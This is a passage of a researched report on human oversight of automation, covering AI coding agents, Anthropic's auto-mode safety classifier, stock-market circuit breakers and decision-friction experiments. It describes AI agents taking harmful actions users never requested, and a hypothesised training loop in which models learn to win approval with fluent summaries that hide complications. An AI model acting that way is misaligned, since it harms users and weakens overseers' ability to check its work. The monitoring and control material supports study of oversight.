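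Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code also depends on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. That developer was the only person who examined the code in 40% of the agents' pull requests. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Studies disagree about how much discussion agents' pull requests receive. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found less discussion of them than of human ones, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than human ones. More comments could mean closer attention or more mistakes in the code.

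### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that badly designed prompts are only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is happening, but still has to step in when the machine fails. An agent's user must know the task well enough to spot a mistake, yet the agent now does the work that would have kept that knowledge fresh. Because mistakes are rare, the user also has little reason to stay alert.

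They describe a possible feedback loop that would make this worse. Companies train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. A tired user may approve an action because the agent's explanation is fluent and confident. If that approval counts as success in training, later versions will tend to produce summaries that are easier to skim and plans that leave out complications, which makes careful review harder. This can happen without any company intending it, whenever developers want correct work but measure approval instead.

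The argument combines two claims, that people who stop doing a task understand less of what is going on and that supervising agents erodes their skill over months or years. Endsley and Kiris's experiment and later work support the first claim, but there is less evidence for the second. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, which does not show that programmers lose the ability to find errors. The feedback loop is a reasonable prediction, but Mitchell and colleagues do not demonstrate it in a deployed system. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so oversight can fail before supervising has had time to reduce anyone's attention or skill.

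Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and employers. Developers could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, ask for approval only for consequential actions, and present related changes together. Employers could rotate reviewers, schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the task without AI, and stop rewarding volume. The person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval. To check whether reviewers are paying attention, employers could also plant errors or see whether review time stays flat as the work becomes more complex. The researchers warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge staff performance. They draw many of these ideas from earlier research but have not tested them together.

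They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons not to count on adaptation, but they don't rule it out. The growing number of interruptions by experienced users may be an early sign that people are adapting.

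The second objection is that clearer explanations and better records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but say that users may not read them, that a wrong explanation can mislead, and that no interface can fully prevent fatigue in long sessions or make up for a user who lacks the skills to oversee the system. Finally, some people think better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on the approvals of inattentive users could make the systems worse. The argument about training is strongest where companies rely on those approvals without checking them against an independent measure of quality.

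### What remains for people when software does the checking

Anthropic has taken most of these decisions away from users. Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Low-risk actions such as reading files go ahead unchecked. A fast filter examines riskier actions, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the filter flags. In the earlier version of auto mode, adding the slower check cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of 52 real cases that should have been blocked and were missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

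The classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification cannot influence it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user to take over.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Another AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more often, the two modes could also be closer in overall harm than these percentages suggest.

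In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches", for example, may mean only the copies of the code on their own computer, not those shared with colleagues. Users know what they meant better than any classifier does, and they can help by saying what an agent must not touch and by reviewing plans before work starts. Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode.

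Mitchell and colleagues would keep people more closely involved, but they too recommend automated checks for matters that need no judgement. The practical disagreement is over how many decisions should stay with people and who should do the work of making those people effective. The classifier is very likely an improvement for someone who clicks through every prompt, but it may let through actions that a careful reader would have refused. Few people can read hundreds of prompts a day carefully, so training, time and clear information will probably achieve more if they go to a small number of important decisions.

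Those decisions can be harder than the ones the classifier removes. A user who has to take over after three blocks may not have looked at the session for an hour and must first work out what the agent was trying to do. Someone also still has to review the finished code. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, leave research agents running overnight in auto mode and find pull requests waiting in the morning. If auto mode does increase the number of pull requests by 25%, a team that was using 85% of its review capacity will need 106%, and its backlog will grow unless it adds reviewers or checks less.

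## Do trading pauses and batch auctions give people time to understand?

Stock exchanges have deliberately slowed automated decisions for decades. US exchanges adopted rules for halting the whole market in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Other exchanges and economists have since designed much shorter delays, some less than a thousandth of a second.

| Design | Time it creates | Who can use the time |
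|---|---|---|
| Speed bump at IEX, a US exchange | 350 microseconds | Programs |
| Proposed batch auctions | About 100 milliseconds | Programs |
| Taiwan's auctions until March 2020 | 5 seconds | People who already know what they want to do |
| First stage of the US rule for single shares | Up to 15 seconds | People who already know what they want to do |
| Pause at the opening in Tokyo | Typically 3 minutes | People making a simple check |
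| US pause in a single share | 5 minutes, or 10 if extended | People making a simple check |
| US market-wide halt | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | People who need to consult others |

A person takes about 200,000 microseconds (millionths of a second) to press a button when a lamp lights up, so the two shortest delays affect only how programs compete with one another.

### The race that batch auctions would remove

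Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a trading firm is offering a share at $100.01 when a jump in the futures market raises the share's value to $100.10. The firm tries to cancel its offer while five rivals try to buy at the old price. If all six are equally fast, the firm has a one-in-six chance of cancelling first, and otherwise it loses 9 cents a share. It has to cover such losses by offering worse prices to everyone, including ordinary investors.

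*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, describes traders' race for speed by comparing the price of E-mini futures with that of a fund that follows the same index. A typical chance to profit from a gap between the two prices lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip for a message between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13.

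Their alternative is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then executes as many as it can at a single price. Suppose three buyers and three sellers send orders during one interval. The buyers want 300 shares at up to $10.04, 100 at up to $10.02 and 300 at up to $10.00. The sellers offer 200 shares at $9.98 or more, 200 at $10.02 or more and 300 at $10.03 or more. The exchange adds up how many shares people would buy and sell at each price.

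| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 700 | 200 | 200 |
| $10.01 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| $10.02 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| $10.03 | 300 | 700 | 300 |
| $10.04 | 300 | 700 | 300 |

More shares can trade at $10.02 than at any other price, so all 400 change hands at that price. The buyer who would have paid $10.04 pays $10.02, and the seller who would have accepted $9.98 receives $10.02. It makes no difference who sent an order first.

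Batching removes most of the advantage of speed. If the rivals are 0.1 milliseconds faster than the firm with the outdated offer, they can exploit that lead only when the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds of the interval, or about one time in 1,000. Even then, several rivals bidding for the same shares would compete on price instead of speed, pushing the price up towards $100.10.

Later measurements suggest that the race matters. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill used London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they could identify who lost each race. Each large British share had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, so 20,000 of them could run one after another in the time a person takes to react. Races accounted for about 20% of trading volume,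 and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The researchers estimated that removing the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. They also estimated that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide, but this figure is rougher because it extends a few weeks of London data to other countries.

IEX deals with the same problem using a speed bump, a long coil of optical fibre that delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. IEX can use that time to update certain orders whose prices follow the wider market, before a faster trader reaches them. The delay wouldn't help without these updates, because delaying everyone equally doesn't change whose order arrives first.

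Neither design gives a person time to judge a trade. Batch auctions might still help investigators understand a crash afterwards, because the sequence of events would be simpler to reconstruct. Budish, Cramton and Shim list this as an advantage, but their main argument is about the cost of trading.

Taiwan's stock exchange moved away from batch auctions on 23 March 2020, when it replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading, which most other large exchanges already used. Even under the old system, five seconds was too short to investigate an unexpected price. The switch also came in the middle of the pandemic crash, so comparing trading costs or price swings before and after would mix the effects of both. A better test would compare Taiwan with similar markets that kept their rules, but even that would be difficult because governments were responding to the pandemic in different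 ways.

### How US exchanges halt trading

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. The US has one set of rules for single shares and another for the whole market.

The rules for single shares, known as "limit up–limit down" (LULD), set a price band around a reference price. According to the LULD Plan website, the reference price is normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either side of it for shares in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes, and for some funds, if the previous day's closing price was above $3. For most other shares above $3, it is 10%. Cheaper shares have wider bands. In the last 25 minutes of the day, all bands double except the 10% ones.

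With a reference price of $25 and a 5% band, nobody can trade the share below $23.75 or above $26.25. A pause then follows in three steps:

1. Selling pushes the lowest offer down to $23.75, and the share enters a "limit state".
2. If buyers take all the offers at that price within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, trading carries on.
3. Otherwise the share's main exchange stops trading in it for five minutes, which it can extend by another five, and then reopens with an auction.

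According to slides from the Jacobs Levy Center (2023), a finance research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the 15-second wait is meant to stop a momentary shortage of buyers or sellers from causing a large price change, while the five-minute pause is meant to let the price move to a new level when there is a real reason for it. A share can fall much more than 5% in a day because the band moves down with the average price.

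Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 index falls from its previous close. If the index closed at 6,000, a fall of 7% to 5,580 halts all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% to 5,220 halts it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 pm. A fall of 20% to 4,800 ends trading for the day, whatever the time.

### Do pauses calm prices?

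Three studies of pauses in single shares reached different answers: *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019); *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA; and *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026). Each measured volatility (how much prices swing) and the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices). A wide spread makes trading expensive.

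| Study | Where | Compared with | Volatility afterwards | Spread afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hautsch and Horvath | Nasdaq | Similar price moves before the rule existed | About twice as high for 30 minutes | Wider |
| Guillaumie and colleagues | European exchanges | The ten minutes before each halt | Lower | Wider |
| Kasahara and Yamada | Tokyo | Shares less likely to pause because of their price level | About 31% lower | Narrower |

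The European result is the weakest evidence that pauses work. A halt begins because prices are swinging unusually widely, so they would probably have calmed somewhat without it. Guillaumie and colleagues also left out halts that followed one another within ten minutes, although they describe these as the clearest cases of market stress.

In a 2017 draft, Hautsch and Horvath compared 195 trading pauses between 2010 and 2014 with 1,755 sharp price moves in the same shares from January 2009 to May 2010, before there were rules for pausing trading in single shares. They used the earlier moves to estimate what would have happened without a pause. Pauses helped traders find a new price, but volatility was higher in the half-hours before and after a pause. The comparison assumes that the market was otherwise much the same in both periods. Average volatility, trading volume and spreads were similar,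 but trading programs could have changed in ways that those averages don't capture.

The Tokyo rules set the limits in yen and not as a percentage, which let Kasahara and Yamada study pauses without comparing different periods. A limit of 30 yen, for example, is 3% of the price of a 1,000-yen share but only 2% of the price of a 1,500-yen share. The second share is more likely to pause after the same percentage move, for a reason that has little to do with its prospects. Using this difference, Kasahara and Yamada estimated that pauses reduced volatility over the next half-hour. A simple comparison of shares that paused with shares that did not gave the opposite result, because the news that causes a pause also makes prices swing.

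Their order records show that traders sent new orders against the direction of the initial move during a pause, and that about 14% of the move had reversed by the time trading began. On 13 March 2020, for example, the orders for Toyota shares at 9:00 am implied a price of 5,850 yen, and the shares began trading nine minutes later at 5,926.

The Tokyo study gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, but the pauses it examined delayed the morning opening rather than interrupting trading. It also covered only the 500 largest companies. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when people most want a pause to work. The exchange's owner supplied the data and published the paper in its own series.

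The two studies also measure different effects. Kasahara and Yamada estimate the effect of a pause in a market where everyone already expects pauses. Hautsch and Horvath compare a market that has the rule with one that doesn't, so their estimate includes any harm from traders acting early because they expect a halt. Both could be right if pauses help once they begin but the prospect of one makes trading more erratic.

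None of the three studies tested whether people understood more after a pause. Hautsch and Horvath found that orders settled around a new price soon after a pause began, and concluded that having the rule matters more than how long the pause lasts. If so, the benefit may come mainly from letting orders accumulate while nobody can trade, as in a batch auction, and programs could place many of those orders.

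### 1,278 halts in one day

On 24 August 2015, after sharp falls in Asia, US share prices dropped as soon as trading opened. The rules triggered 1,278 trading pauses that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The average in an earlier period was about 29 a day, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017). One person who spent five minutes studying each pause would have needed 106 hours.

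Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds that people can buy and sell like shares. To judge whether such a fund is cheap, a trader needs to know what the shares it owns are worth. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces a summary by the SEC's staff, reports that by 9:35 am the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. A trader could use a five-minute pause to think about a fund's price but still lack current prices for many of the shares in it.

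Trading in several funds paused repeatedly, with an average of just over three pauses for each product affected. A critic quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said that five minutes was not always enough for the underlying markets to stabilise, so trading in some funds halted again soon after reopening. Longer pauses might have helped by letting more shares start trading first. However, Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of offers to buy and sell. A longer pause would not necessarily have reversed these.

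The delayed openings also kept the market-wide halt from starting. The halt depends on the official S&P 500 index, which used the previous Friday's closing price for any NYSE share that had not yet opened there, so it showed a fall of only 5.2%. The largest fund that follows the index fell 7.8%, and its holdings, calculated from actual trades, were down 8%. A 7% fall in the index would have triggered a 15-minute halt.

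### Four market-wide halts in March 2020

A 7% fall in the S&P 500 halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, including the one on 16 March, which began after one second. These are the best examples of people using halts to coordinate. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), NYSE started a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before each halt and kept it open until every stock was trading again.

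Staff at the futures exchange CME relied on this call to learn that the halt had begun, then manually halted trading on their own exchange. This took about a minute, during which around 4,400 contracts changed hands. The delay mattered little in a 15-minute halt, but exchanges could not have coordinated a pause of a few seconds this way.

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market "without causing harm". Prices swung less after trading resumed, but price swings usually shrink as the morning goes on, and there was no similar market without a halt for comparison. The group consisted of exchanges and the industry's own regulator, advised by large trading and investment firms, all of which had reason to defend a system they run or use.

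On three of the four days, including 16 March, when it ended down 12%, the index closed below its level at the start of the halt. The halts were never supposed to stop investors from lowering prices in response to a pandemic, so these falls don't mean that they failed. Nobody could work out the economic effects of a new disease in 15 minutes, but traders could check which of their orders were still waiting, raise cash and look for buyers.

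*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also covers the March halts and reports that volatility and spreads rose immediately after the market reopened, but that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. Researchers at WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that share prices became more stable and more informative after the halts. The findings may cover different periods, since a market can be disorderly for the first few minutes and then settle.

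### The magnet effect

A trader who expects a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later. If many traders do this, they push the price towards the threshold for a halt and help to cause it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show how the prospect of a trading halt can unsettle a market even if nobody panics. In their model, investors disagree about how well shares will do. Optimists borrow from pessimists to buy more shares, which is safe as long as they can sell some whenever the price falls. They can't sell during a halt, so they must sell the shares they bought with borrowed money before it starts. Those shares must go to the pessimists, who will buy them only at a lower price. Investors anticipate this, so prices swing more and trading increases as the market approaches the threshold for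 a halt.

Larger price swings make a halt more likely. Suppose the index is 2 percentage points above the threshold for a halt, and its change over the rest of the day has a standard deviation of 2 points. If it moves at random, it has about a 32% chance of reaching the threshold. If the prospect of a halt raises the standard deviation to 3 points, the chance rises to about 50%.

More time to think would not remove this effect, because the investors in the model already understand the situation. They sell because they will not be able to trade during a halt. In the same model, halts can make investors better off overall if much of the trading they prevent is mistaken speculation. Halts do more harm when investors trade mainly to share risks, for instance when someone who can no longer afford a loss sells to someone who can.

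Evidence from real markets is divided. Chen and colleagues report that US data support their model. WFE found the opposite in March 2020, when traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Guillaumie and colleagues cite a study from Taiwan in which prices sped up as they approached a share's upper limit, with only weak evidence of this near the lower limit. A study from India found more trading near the lower limit but not near the upper one. Fear of being unable to sell could explain the Indian result but not the Taiwanese one. Researchers also have to separate a magnet effect from ordinary momentum, since a market that has fallen 6% on bad news may well reach a 7% fall anyway.

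### China's four days

China introduced market-wide circuit breakers at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rules, the index fell far enough to trigger both. On Thursday it did so again, and the market closed 30 minutes after opening, including the 15-minute pause. The regulator suspended the rules that evening, and the index rose by 2% the next day.

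China's thresholds were too close together. After the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of only 2 percentage points would shut them out until the next day. The US thresholds leave 6 points between the first two halts and 7 between the second and third. Wang, Kim and colleagues found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

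The episode illustrates how the magnet effect could work, but it can't prove that the rules caused the falls. Investors were already worried about China's economy and its falling currency, and they expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to end that week. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the circuit breakers. The recovery on Friday is weak evidence too, because the authorities also announced new limits on sales by large shareholders. Share prices fell steeply again later in January, when the circuit breakers were no longer in force.

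The four days in China also cannot show that market-wide halts fail in general. China tested one pair of closely spaced thresholds, in a market that was already under stress and whose traders had never traded under them. A fair test of the design would vary the thresholds while keeping everything else the same, which no regulator can do with a national market.

### How long should a pause last?

A longer pause gives people more time to gather information but keeps them from trading for longer. *NASDAQ Trading Halts*, an older study of halts for company news, found that volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level when shares reopened after a five-minute period for posting prices. The increase was much smaller when shares reopened the next morning after a 90-minute period. This supports longer pauses, although investors had also had all night to read the news before the morning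 reopenings.

Brugler and Linton found the opposite for falling shares in London, where longer auctions after a halt were associated with worse trading in the halted share. They also found that halts helped stop such problems from spreading to other shares when the market was falling. A halt's effect on one share may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the whole market.

European exchanges halt trading for different lengths of time. In 2016 halts averaged about four minutes on most exchanges, but 10 minutes in Milan and 12 in Brussels, and one halt in Milan lasted 50. Tokyo's rule is more flexible, because a pause ends as soon as new orders bring the price back within the limit. Otherwise the exchange widens the limit every three minutes until the orders can trade. Pauses therefore last longer in harder cases, and no one has to choose the right length in advance.

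Guillaumie and colleagues found that when the main exchange halted a share, trading in it also dropped sharply on exchanges that remained open, an effect they call a "hidden" circuit breaker. Investors seemed to be waiting for the main exchange to set a new price. In the crash of May 2010, by contrast, orders for Accenture shares may have moved to exchanges with fewer buyers.

Regulators also have to decide how much to tell traders in advance. Only about half of the European exchanges in ESMA's study published their thresholds. Secrecy might weaken the magnet effect, but it also makes it harder for firms to prepare to trade when a halt comes. In 2024 ESMA proposed that exchanges disclose more about their circuit breakers, and the industry association FIA (2024) supported the proposal.

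None of these pauses is long enough for people to work out what caused a failure as serious as Knight Capital's or the crash of 2010. In five minutes, a trader can check whether their own firm is sending the orders, cancel them and ring a colleague. A pause would have given Citigroup's covering desk more time to do this, but it would have prevented further losses only if someone had thought to check the bank's own orders before trading resumed.

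## Do deliberate delays improve decisions made with AI?

Software that advises one person can slow that person alone, whereas a trading pause stops everyone in a market at once. Designers can delay the advice, ask for the person's own answer before showing it, or require a check before the person acts on it. They call these added steps and delays friction. If the insurer's system recommends a decision on each claim and leaves the final choice to a reviewer, it might show the file for 30 seconds before the recommendation appears, or have the reviewer record "pay" or "refuse" first. It might also disable the "refuse" button until the reviewer picks out the policy clause that justifies a refusal.

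The case for friction starts from a distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate reasoning. People who receive a lot of advice rarely reason about each piece and instead adopt a rule of thumb, such as "the system is usually right". Researchers call it cognitive forcing when a design interrupts this habit and makes people reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs have the same purpose.

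However, people may not use the extra time to think, and a delay might work simply by making the advice look worse. Maastricht University's *A system’s response time and its psychological consequences* describes nine studies in which 1,928 people judged an algorithm's predictions to be of lower quality when they came slowly. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), people also rely less on slow predictions because they think predicting should be easy for an algorithm. If that is all a delay does, people will reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

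### Waiting 30 seconds for advice

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports that people judge an algorithm's accuracy better when they have to wait for it. Better judgment of accuracy does not necessarily lead to better decisions, because a reviewer may know that a system is wrong a quarter of the time and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

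Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, measured the decisions people made with AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, answer before seeing it, or click a button to see it.

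| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Friction reduced overreliance, which means following AI advice that is wrong. Wrong advice had lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and friction restored 19 of them. Over all questions, however, people did about equally well with and without friction. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 67% with friction. That gap comes from rounded averages and may be due to chance, but we would expect a small drop in accuracy on good advice if friction makes people more sceptical of all advice.

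The effects of the wait, the first answer and the button did not differ significantly, but with only about 45 people per design, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. People who had to wait saw a message that the AI was processing the image, so they had no reason to suspect that the delay was meant to make them think.

### Thinking or only waiting?

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to try to separate thinking from waiting. They asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week. Everyone then judged, without AI, eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages contained an error.

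One group could ask a chatbot to write text for them from the start. The second group's chatbot acted as a tutor until they had stated a position and at least one argument for it, and then it would write for them too. The third group's chatbot also started as a tutor, but it would write on request after a set time, matched to someone in the second group, regardless of what they had written by then. A fourth group had no AI.

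People who first had to produce an argument later judged the passages in 17.4 minutes on average, compared with 20.3 minutes for those who only had to wait and 22.2 minutes for those who had the full chatbot from the start. But the people who had to argue first were not significantly more accurate. They detected and correctly classified 44% of the errors, compared with 45% for those who waited and 38% for those with immediate access.

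Su and colleagues suggest that early thinking helped people understand the subject, which made later checking quicker. If so, people who wrote the whole essay without AI should have been at least as quick, but they took 21.0 minutes. The comparison with waiting is also weakened because Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and a timer fault kept the full chatbot from 14 of the group's 94 members.

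Still, the waiting group gives some evidence of what people do during a delay. Sixty of them gained access to the full chatbot before they finished. When they did, 38 had not yet written both a position and an argument, including 16 who had written nothing, although some of those 16 may have been reading the sources.

People who have formed their own answer can still be misled by bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared how 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model disagreed with a physician and was wrong, physicians resisted its advice 92% of the time if it cited no source that seemed to support the advice, but only 35% of the time if it cited one. The study did not test delays, but it suggests that a reviewer who must check whether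 a source supports the advice could complete the check and still be misled.

There is less evidence for checks before acting than for delays or having people answer first. A permission prompt is one such check, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command despite it. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that cognitive forcing can even increase people's bias towards automated advice.

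### When time is short

A delay can do harm when time is already short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people the role of a city councillor. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. A chatbot based on GPT-4o was available for all, part or none of that time. Essays were scored mainly on the number of valid arguments.

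| Chatbot available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes, those who got the chatbot late scored about half as much as those who had it early. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got it late scored higher. The finding that the best timing depends on the time available was statistically significant, but the differences between the 30-minute groups were not significant on their own.

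When people had 30 minutes, late access produced almost the same score as no access, so the benefit may have come from working without the chatbot at the start. But late access made essays less one-sided than no access did. Eight of the 48 people with late access had argued only against the offer, then added about two arguments for it after consulting the chatbot.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) studied shorter decisions. Participants used a set of rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens, helped by an AI that recommended the best medicine 60% of the time. In the first experiment, with 159 people, those working against a timer took 39 seconds per alien if they saw the AI's advice at once and 56 seconds if they had to give their own answer first.

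In the second experiment, 316 people worked either with or without a timer throughout. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice immediately were faster and followed more bad advice than those who answered first, but their accuracy was similar. Without a timer, answering first made no significant difference even to how much bad advice people followed. The experiment therefore did not clearly reproduce the earlier result about meals, although Buçinca and Gajos worked on both studies.

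In the first experiment, people who had worked against the timer also kept up their fast pace after it disappeared. If the same happens at work, insurance reviewers who are rushed to clear a backlog may not return to careful reading as soon as it is gone.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) proposes giving people more time only when the AI is unsure. If total time is fixed and extra time helps people move away from a wrong suggestion, the best policy is to spend as long as possible on low-confidence cases and as little as possible on the rest. A reviewer with an hour for 30 claims could spend four minutes on each of the ten least certain and one minute on each of the others. According to Swaroop and colleagues, research on this approach found that more time reduced the influence of the AI's suggestion. The policy fails when the AI is confident but wrong, so the paper recommends a minimum time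 for every case.

### What friction costs, and whether it wears off

People tend to like the most effective forms of friction least. In the meal experiment, the more people trusted and liked a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. The average dislike was mild, though. People rated their wish to use the designs with friction at 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for the others, which was not a significant difference, but they found the designs with friction more complex. In the essay experiment, people who had to argue first reported more effort than those with immediate access, but no more disruption to their writing.

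*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that delays changed how people rated a model's answers but not how mentally demanding the task felt. A delay with no visible purpose can also look like a fault. After 20-second waits, one participant wondered whether the internet connection had failed.

Friction may also help some people more than others, though how much more depends on the measure. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, friction raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed it more. Among those who enjoyed it less, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. But the gains for finding the right ingredient alone were similar, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. *Drag or Traction* (2026),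 a study of designers who used AI to generate ideas, found that attitudes to friction differed too. Some designers called it "liberating", while others found it only a drag.

These experiments were too short to show whether people get used to friction. The meal study took about 15 minutes, and the alien puzzles took 20. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions uses single sessions, so it is unclear whether the effects last. It describes a few longer studies, including one in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI more over time despite recognising its flaws, but these tracked reliance on AI and did not test friction.

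The closest long trials did not test deliberate delays. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) followed 31 people for four weeks, some of whom used an AI tool meant to encourage them to exercise. Their performance held up, but their rate of improvement levelled off after two weeks, and their comments suggested they had got used to the tool. In *DataCrumb* (2026), people lived for three days with a device that signalled whenever websites tracked them. They were curious at first and later grew tired of the signals, but they kept the device running.

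Staff who hear the same alarm too often respond less, so a daily 30-second wait probably wouldn't keep its effect for years. There seems to be no long trial measuring how fast the effect of friction in AI advice fades. An insurer could run one by adding friction for half its reviewers over six months, then comparing how often each half followed planted bad recommendations at the start and at the end.

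### Who should set the pace?

Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, argues that slowness is valuable only when people choose it. Akhtar reviewed 134 interactive systems from 1996 to 2026 and found that the system set the pace in 51, the user set it in 41, and the two shared control in 42. Akhtar scored each system from 0 to 14 on seven qualities meant to support reflection, such as leaving people to interpret their own experience. User-paced systems averaged 7.4, compared with 4.2 for system-paced ones.

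Some of that gap is built into the scoring, because control over pace is one of the seven qualities. Without it, the averages are 5.7 and 3.8. The scores are also based on the systems' designs, not their results, so they don't measure whether anyone thought harder or made fewer mistakes. Two people independently coded the systems and agreed on who set the pace in only 62% of cases. Akhtar chose the systems as notable examples, so 51 out of 134 is not an estimate of how common imposed pacing is. Only 12 of the systems were designed for working or deciding with AI.

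Akhtar's argument is mainly about autonomy, and the review explicitly excludes delays imposed to improve accuracy from its definition of reflective computing. The meal experiment provides some evidence on accuracy. People who chose whether and when to see the AI's advice did not do significantly worse than those who had to wait for it.

If users have full control of the pace, however, the people who follow the most bad advice are probably the least likely to pause. Swaroop and colleagues found that these people also tended to answer fastest, and that those who did so in the first half of the session usually did so in the second. A hasty decision may be the user's own business if it harms only them, but a hasty refusal harms the claimant. The insurer could require reviewers to give a first answer on the riskiest claims and let them take longer over any claim they wish. It could also show the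 recommendation as soon as a reviewer has recorded a reason, since waiting longer would waste the time of someone who has already thought about the claim.

### When is a delay worth it?

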